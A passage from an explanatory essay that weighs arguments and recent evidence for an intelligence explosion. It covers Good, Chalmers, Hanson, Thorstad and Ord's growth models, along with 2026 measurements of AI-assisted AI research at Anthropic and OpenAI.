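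The assumption about code is fairly realistic. The developers of a neural network do not choose its billions of internal numbers, but they normally have a copy of them. If the machine learns more after its release, Alexander suggests telling the designer everything it has observed. He allows one exception. If two designers each write part of a machine and keep that part secret from the other, neither knows the whole code, so the machine could be more intelligent than both.

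It is much harder for a designer to know that its machine is truthful. The theorem requires A to know that whatever B claims to know about ordinals is true, including claims that B has not yet made. Alexander argues that a designer who wants a highly intelligent machine should build it not to believe mathematical falsehoods, but a designer can try to do this without knowing whether it has succeeded. A developer who tests a system on a million problems has evidence that it is reliable but no proof. Without that knowledge, the second step fails and the theorem does not establish which agent is more intelligent. The designer could still try many machines and keep whichever performs best.

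Even when both assumptions hold, Alexander's measure ignores speed. It would rank a mathematician above a theorem-proving machine if the mathematician knew the machine's code and knew that it never erred, because with unlimited time the mathematician could work through everything the machine would ever prove. This would be true even if the machine proved in an afternoon what the mathematician would need a million years to check. Speed matters to Good's argument because the argument is about what machines can do in practice.

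The result about infinite chains depends less on the definition of intelligence, but it allows chains of any finite length. In Chalmers's example, 49 generations are enough to reach superintelligence.

Chalmers's argument assumes that intelligence behaves like the real numbers, where enough equal gains will pass any level. Alexander uses the ordinals to show how this could fail, since starting at 0 and repeatedly adding 1 never reaches ω, the first infinite ordinal. He imagines a master designer that spends eternity building better and better machines, all less intelligent than itself. Even gains that never shrink would therefore guarantee superintelligence only if the assumption about real numbers holds.

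### One machine against a whole economy

Good's machine would outperform any single engineer, but it might still achieve less than the thousands of engineers, chipmakers and suppliers whose work made it possible. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this at length in late 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for.

Hanson thought that growth usually comes from many innovations, most of them small, which people and companies sell to or copy from one another. He imagined a company, UberTool, that develops tools that improve each other and keeps them to itself until it can overtake everyone else. Real companies rarely get far this way, because the rest of the world is also improving its tools, and a company usually does better by trading with it. Hanson's example was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, whose team developed the computer mouse in the 1960s while deliberately building tools that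 would help it build better tools. The tools were influential, but the team did not take over the economy.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's project was not recursive enough. Better screens and pointing devices helped people with a small part of their work but did not improve their brains, whereas an AI could improve the part of itself that does the thinking. He added that humans had surpassed the other apes without trading with them.

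This dispute rested on a disagreement about what intelligence consists of. Hanson thought it was mostly a large stock of knowledge and specialized skills, which takes many contributors to build. Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights into how minds work to matter more. Today's language models give each view some support. They depend on an enormous stock of human writing, as Hanson's view would suggest, but they learn from it through a fairly general method, which fits Yudkowsky's.

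In the 2012 symposium, Hanson instead objected that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be significant. Average IQ scores had been rising by about three points per decade (the Flynn effect), and he argued that this trend and cultural progress would together eventually produce superintelligence anyway. Chalmers's reply defended the importance of AI, though not of any one machine. He said that at this rate people would gain only 90 points in 300 years, and he saw little reason to expect culture to close the remaining gap within centuries.

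A better answer to Hanson's earlier point is that one AI system could do the work of many people, because its owner could run many copies. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the Singularity*, assume that the research effort AI systems supply grows roughly in proportion to the effective computing power available to run them. In an online discussion of the paper, Kirk-Giannini imagined copying a talented researcher, Ava. The copies would start with the same ideas but could retrain and develop new ones, while a company that kept hiring people would have to accept weaker and weaker candidates. A commenter replied that a company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory" whose members all shared the same blind spots.

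Neither of them has measured how much a thousand copies would achieve. An explosion does not require one machine to outperform the whole economy. If Hanson is right, growth could still become extremely fast as many companies and AI systems improved each other. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be one contributor among many, and Good would be wrong to call it the last invention people need make. Power would also be less likely to end up with whoever built it.

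### Whether the gains shrink

Thorstad makes the most detailed case that improvements would become too small or too slow for an explosion. He accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent concept and that machines may approach the human level, but he doubts that rapid growth could continue while intelligence rose by several orders of magnitude.

The single example of Turing does not persuade Thorstad, because it dates from before researchers had used up the easy discoveries. He grants that design ability may have grown in proportion to intelligence, or faster, then. But Chalmers needs evidence that it would keep doing so over many generations of machines.

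Rapid growth often stops. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model implied that it would become infinite by 2026. The population is now about 8 billion, and forecasters expect it to level off.

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easy fish first and then spend longer and longer on each of the rest. He gives several examples:

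- **Medicines:** In the 1950s, drug companies won US approval for more than 40 drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, the figure was less than one.
- **Farming:** From 1971 to 1991, developed countries increased agricultural research spending by more than 60%, but growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15%.
- **Computer chips:** Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold. Chips kept improving at the same rate only because companies put far more people and money into research.

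Thorstad thinks replacing human researchers with machines would not solve this, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking for them. He accepts that machines could cope better with one cause of the decline, the growing amount that researchers have to know.

Thorstad also uses the chip figures to criticize Bostrom's argument for an 18-month singularity. Bostrom assumed that research effort stayed roughly constant. Thorstad replies that it rose eighteen-fold, and that more powerful hardware is not the same as more intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

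Thorstad is right that Bostrom's assumption was false, but correcting it changes less than one might expect. If chips doubled in capacity every two years, they doubled 21 or 22 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort rose eighteen-fold over that period, so each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before. But each doubling added twice as much capacity as the last, so the research needed to add one unit of capacity fell by about 43% per doubling, compared with the 50% that Bostrom's assumption implies.

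Whether chip progress would speed up or slow down then depends on how much research the better chips could do. Suppose that machines do all the research, that the first doubling takes 24 months, and that each doubling needs 14% more research than the last. Leaving aside physical limits and the time needed to build factories, there are three simple possibilities:

| Effect of each doubling on research effort | Time taken by successive doublings | Outcome |
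|---|---|---|
| No increase | 24, 27, 31 months and so on | Steady slowdown |
| Increases by the same amount each time | 24, 14, 10 months, falling to about 8, then rising again | A burst of progress, then a slowdown |
| Doubles | 24, 14, 8, 4 months and so on | Finite-time singularity in under five years |

The fall in research productivity does not by itself rule out an intelligence explosion. Progress can speed up even as ideas get harder to find, if research effort grows faster than the difficulty.

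Thorstad's stronger evidence suggests that more computing power may not produce a proportionate increase in ability. He cites a 2022 survey in which Neil Thompson and colleagues examined chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modeling of underground oil reservoirs. In all five fields, computing power had grown exponentially, but performance had improved only linearly. If AI researchers' output followed the same pattern, the middle row of the table would be closest to the truth.

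These results depend partly on how people measure performance. Chess and Go players are usually compared by Elo rating. A 400-point advantage means odds of about ten to one, and every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so a program whose rating rises linearly improves its odds against a fixed opponent exponentially. Thorstad invites defenders of the intelligence explosion to suggest measures that show exponential gains, and these odds are one such measure. But it is not obvious that a program with ten times better odds is ten times more intelligent, or ten times better at research.

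A commenter on *Rebooting the Singularity* raised a similar problem, pointing out that OpenAI's models needed exponentially more computing power for linear gains in accuracy. Kirk-Giannini answered that accuracy on a single task is the wrong comparison, because extra copies of an AI researcher would work on different tasks in parallel. This answer is reasonable if research divides easily into separate tasks, but less convincing if progress depends on one difficult idea, which a thousand copies may be no more likely to have than ten.

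McDermott tried to derive a limit on AI improvement from the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which says that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but no fast general method for finding them. Most experts believe the conjecture, but it would not settle whether there is such a limit. It concerns the hardest cases of a problem as they grow larger, and nobody has shown that improving an AI system is a problem of this kind. A designer also needs only a better machine each time, not the best possible one.

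Recent defenders of the explosion tend to claim less than Good did. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, which they consider much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also argue that evidence from machine learning makes the strong version plausible. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* is more cautious, concluding that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but that self-improvement could still quickly change AI capabilities enough to matter for safety. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats recursive self-improvement as a possible route to growth faster than exponential, but cites Thorstad for the view that sustained growth of this kind is a strong assumption.

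Diminishing gains would prevent an explosion only if they set in early enough and research effort did not grow fast enough to make up for them. In the middle row of the table, about 24 doublings would pass before one took longer than the first, and by then capacity would have grown roughly 17 million-fold. That might be enough to reach superintelligence, depending on how much the extra capacity raised intelligence, even though growth would not accelerate endlessly as in Bostrom's example.

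## Whether the loop can run fast, and what AI research now shows

Good gave no rate for an "intelligence explosion", and later writers use the term for different speeds. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI-driven progress that achieves years of advances in months or less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses it only for capabilities that go to infinity in a finite time. The speed depends on how much each round of improvement adds and how long a round takes.

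### The growth equation

Many recent models start from the work of the economist Charles Jones, who in 1995 described how research effort turns into better technology. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, applied his approach to AI systems that do research as well as people. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, reduces it to one equation:

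dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

- **A** is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research it does with a given amount of computing power. dA/dt is how fast A improves.
- **C** is the computing power that runs the AI researchers.
- **δ** is the productivity of each researcher.
- **λ** measures how well research divides among many researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many achieve twice as much. Below 1, they duplicate or obstruct one another's work.
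- **β** measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

Jones's original equation is dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β), where L is the number of researchers. When AI systems do the research, L equals C × A, because doubling software efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting C × A for L gives the equation above.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ C^λ A^(λ−β). If computing power is fixed, only A can change this rate. When λ is greater than β, the rate rises as A rises, so growth eventually becomes faster than any exponential. When λ equals β, growth is exponential, and when λ is less than β, growth is slower than exponential.

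Suppose that the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, that λ is 0.8 and that β is 0.5. The next two doublings take 9.7 and 7.9 months, and infinitely many doublings would take about 64 months in total. If λ is instead 0.5 and β is 0.8, the first three doublings take 12, 14.8 and 18.2 months, and progress keeps slowing. The falling research productivity that Thorstad cites means that β is above zero, but it does not show whether β is above λ.

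Papers on this subject use the letter r for two different numbers. Ord uses it for the exponent 1+λ−β, which is 1.3 in the faster example. Others use it for the ratio λ/β, which is 1.6 in the same example. This ratio is the number of times efficiency eventually doubles for each doubling of research effort. Both numbers exceed 1 exactly when λ exceeds β.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson looked for evidence on the ratio by comparing how fast AI software had improved with how fast the number of researchers had grown. They found that the software had probably improved faster, which puts the ratio above 1. Chan and colleagues cite later estimates by Ho and Whitfill that put it between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. They calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year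 and a half if the ratio stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress.

These estimates come from a period when people did nearly all the research, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the data are limited. The equation also describes efficiency rather than intelligence. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion," since it produces more and more researchers of the same ability. He regards this as a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

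However, efficiency and ability are not interchangeable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that if more researchers could always make up for less ability, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper calls this implausible, so it models the share of research tasks that AI can do separately from how efficiently AI does them.

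### Computing power and other bottlenecks

The growth equation includes the computing power needed to run AI researchers, but not the computing power they need for their experiments. A million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

Whitfill and Wu tested this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, researchers and computing power were substitutes, so extra researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. In a second model, which accounted for the growing size of leading AI systems, the two were complements, so extra researchers would achieve little without more chips.

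The data therefore support opposite answers about whether better software alone could cause an explosion, depending on whether useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models. If they do, Chan and colleagues say, the limited evidence suggests that it could not. But researchers can already predict some results at large scale from very small experiments, and AI systems might find ways to predict more.

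Better software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better software. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the strengths of these two links, so one bottleneck can weaken the whole loop. If a 1% improvement in software raises capability by 0.5%, and 1% more capability speeds up software research by 0.8%, the loop has a strength of 0.4. They add this to the direct effect of existing ideas on new ones, which is 1−β in Jones's equation. If β is 0.5, the total is 0.9, and progress slows because the total is below 1. Scarce chips, a lack of training data or a few tasks that only people can do would reduce the total further.

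Chan and colleagues cite a projection that, after 2028, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Developers can avoid this shortage in mathematics and programming, where models learn from their own attempts because a computer can check the answers, but in biology an AI system may have to wait for a laboratory experiment.

More chips would help, but building factories takes years. Davidson and colleagues found that automating both hardware and software research fast enough could in principle cause an explosion, even if some tasks remained hard to automate. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, guessed that software alone had a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance of fitting more than ten years into the same time.

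### Generation time

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, so every gain immediately helps produce the next. Bostrom's 18-month singularity depends on the same assumption. Ord objects that AI improves in steps, because developers have to build a new system before it can help develop its successor. He calls the time each round of this loop takes the generation time.

If every step takes the same time, capability cannot become infinite by any fixed date, however large the steps are. Only a finite number of steps fit before that date, and each adds a finite amount. Ord proves that a finite-time singularity occurs if and only if both of these conditions hold:

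- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- Capability grows without bound as the steps continue.

A singularity requires the steps to shorten fast enough that their total time is finite. If they take 1 year, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, infinitely many steps fit into two years. If they take 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, their total eventually passes any number of years, so there is no singularity. The gains do not have to grow from step to step, but their total must increase without limit. Adding 1 unit of capability at each step is enough, and so is adding 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. Gains that halve each time are not enough, because their total is finite.

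Solomonoff's speed explosion, in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before, meets both conditions. Now suppose that no step can take less than three months:

| Time | Speed with no minimum step | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 2 times | 2 times |
| Year 3 | 4 times | 4 times |
| Year 3.5 | 8 times | 8 times |
| Year 3.75 | 16 times | 16 times |
| Year 4 | Passes every finite level | 32 times |
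| Year 5 | – | 512 times |
| Year 6 | – | 8,192 times |

With the minimum, growth eventually becomes exponential, at 16-fold a year. That is still very fast, so Ord's theorem is a much greater problem for people who predict a singularity than for Good, who claimed only that machines would leave people far behind. Ord warns that AI research running at ten times its human speed would bring a decade of progress every year, which could be dangerous even without a singularity.

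A minimum of about three months is realistic for some steps, since Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take that long or longer. Developers could shorten the wait by making training more efficient or by improving an existing model instead of starting again, though nobody knows by how much. An AI system can already rewrite its surrounding software in seconds, but Ord expects such improvements to run out soon if the model itself stays the same. At the other extreme, replacing the technology that prints the most advanced chips could take decades.

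Ord thinks an explosion might therefore have several phases. Progress would start at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain, then accelerate as AI shortened the steps. It would settle into a faster exponential once the steps could get no shorter, and level off as the systems approached some limit. That limit might be the best possible intelligence, but the design of neural networks or a lack of data might make progress level off much earlier.

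People in the early phases could not easily tell what was coming. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it would be growing faster than any exponential, but that pattern never produces a singularity. Ord points out that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out a singularity, because whether one occurs depends on what happens at every later level of capability.

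How fast progress appears also depends on the measure. Suppose a system makes one mistake in 100 tasks, its successor makes one in 1,000, and so on. The average number of tasks between mistakes grows without limit, while the share of correct answers rises from 99% to 99.9% and can never pass 100%. Ord warns that the time horizon, one of the most widely used measures of AI progress, has a similar weakness.

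### AI that helps to build AI

In Good's paragraph, people build an ultraintelligent machine, which then designs better ones. But AI began to help design AI long before any machine met Good's definition. Ord's examples include two narrow systems. One, from a 2016 project, found better methods for training neural networks. The other, from 2022, found faster ways to multiply matrices, an operation that neural networks perform constantly.

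This help has since become part of everyday work. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, cite Anthropic's figures for its own staff. AI wrote a few percent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Google reports using AI, to varying degrees, in almost all of its coding, technical design and research ideation. These reports show how much work AI does, but not how much it speeds the work up, since the code that AI writes may be the easiest part.

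METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives models tasks that people have also completed. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and reached 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks in November 2026.

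Each doubling of an AI system's time horizon may not represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes some of the early progress look too impressive, but it does not undermine the recent doublings, because difficulty rose fairly steadily on longer tasks.

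A more serious doubt is whether the results carry over to real research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on benchmarks with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The benchmark estimate of the length of task AI can complete 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicted.

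The evidence on research judgment is mixed. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, so they were still well short of Good's definition.

AI does better at some narrower kinds of judgment. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that in some situations AI systems are better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work and which next steps are worth taking. Better choices could ease the shortage of computing power for experiments, because researchers would waste less of it.

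### Whether AI is causing the speed-up

Rapid progress does not show that the loop is responsible, because companies have also spent far more on chips and staff and found new training methods. The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team used an index combining scores on many benchmarks to estimate that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

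METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the size of the acceleration is uncertain. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and the estimate is 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached its 80% figure.

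In a 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Coding agents were too weak then to explain the change. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed about a year later, so it may just have been late to benefit from the same training method. METR partly agrees. It thinks that factors other than AI assistance probably mattered more in late 2025, but that AI assistance has since become the main cause.

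In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed OpenAI's figures on how well 13 of its models predicted unseen computer code before any reinforcement learning. The models' prediction error, on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

The commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that people may have caused most of this faster improvement. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up this stage of training, and its March 2026 model combined two years of research at once. The company could then use computing power it could not exploit before. If so, the improvement should slow once OpenAI has caught up.

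Prediction error also doesn't capture much of what makes a model useful. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same error, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, largely because of reinforcement learning.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Even if AI has doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, progress might continue at that pace without accelerating further. An explosion requires each improvement in AI to speed up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one.

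Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how close AI research is to that point. They calculated that for acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point on a standard capability index would have to make research at least 15% more productive. Using engineers' reports about their own work, they estimated the actual gain per point at about 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a ten-point rise in the index would make research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with the roughly 4 times needed. They describe this as a rough calculation and think the gain per point has been rising.

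Their paper came out in September, before METR's study of Anthropic. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes from that study that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had expected, but he is less sure that an explosion will follow. Progress roughly doubled in speed without a matching increase in the growth of computing power, which counts against the view that a shortage of chips would cancel out any gain from extra researchers. The shortage could still take effect later, and Davidson thinks the question "could go either way."

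A year earlier, El Louadi had written in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) that the record contained "exactly zero instances" of what Good described. He argued that people had devised every major advance in AI design, that experiments in self-improvement had stalled after one or two rounds, and that progress had followed smooth trends with no sign of acceleration. He also pointed out that annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending on research rose almost fivefold.

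The MMLU figures are weak evidence, because gains on any test must shrink as scores approach 100%. The claim that there was no acceleration is out of date, whatever caused the changes of 2026. El Louadi is still right that nobody has observed AI repeatedly improving itself without human help. But in his famous paragraph, Good predicts an explosion only after someone builds an ultraintelligent machine, so the absence of one before then is not evidence against his prediction. El Louadi also attributes to Good a claim about speed and a quotation about the outcome, neither of which appears in that paragraph.
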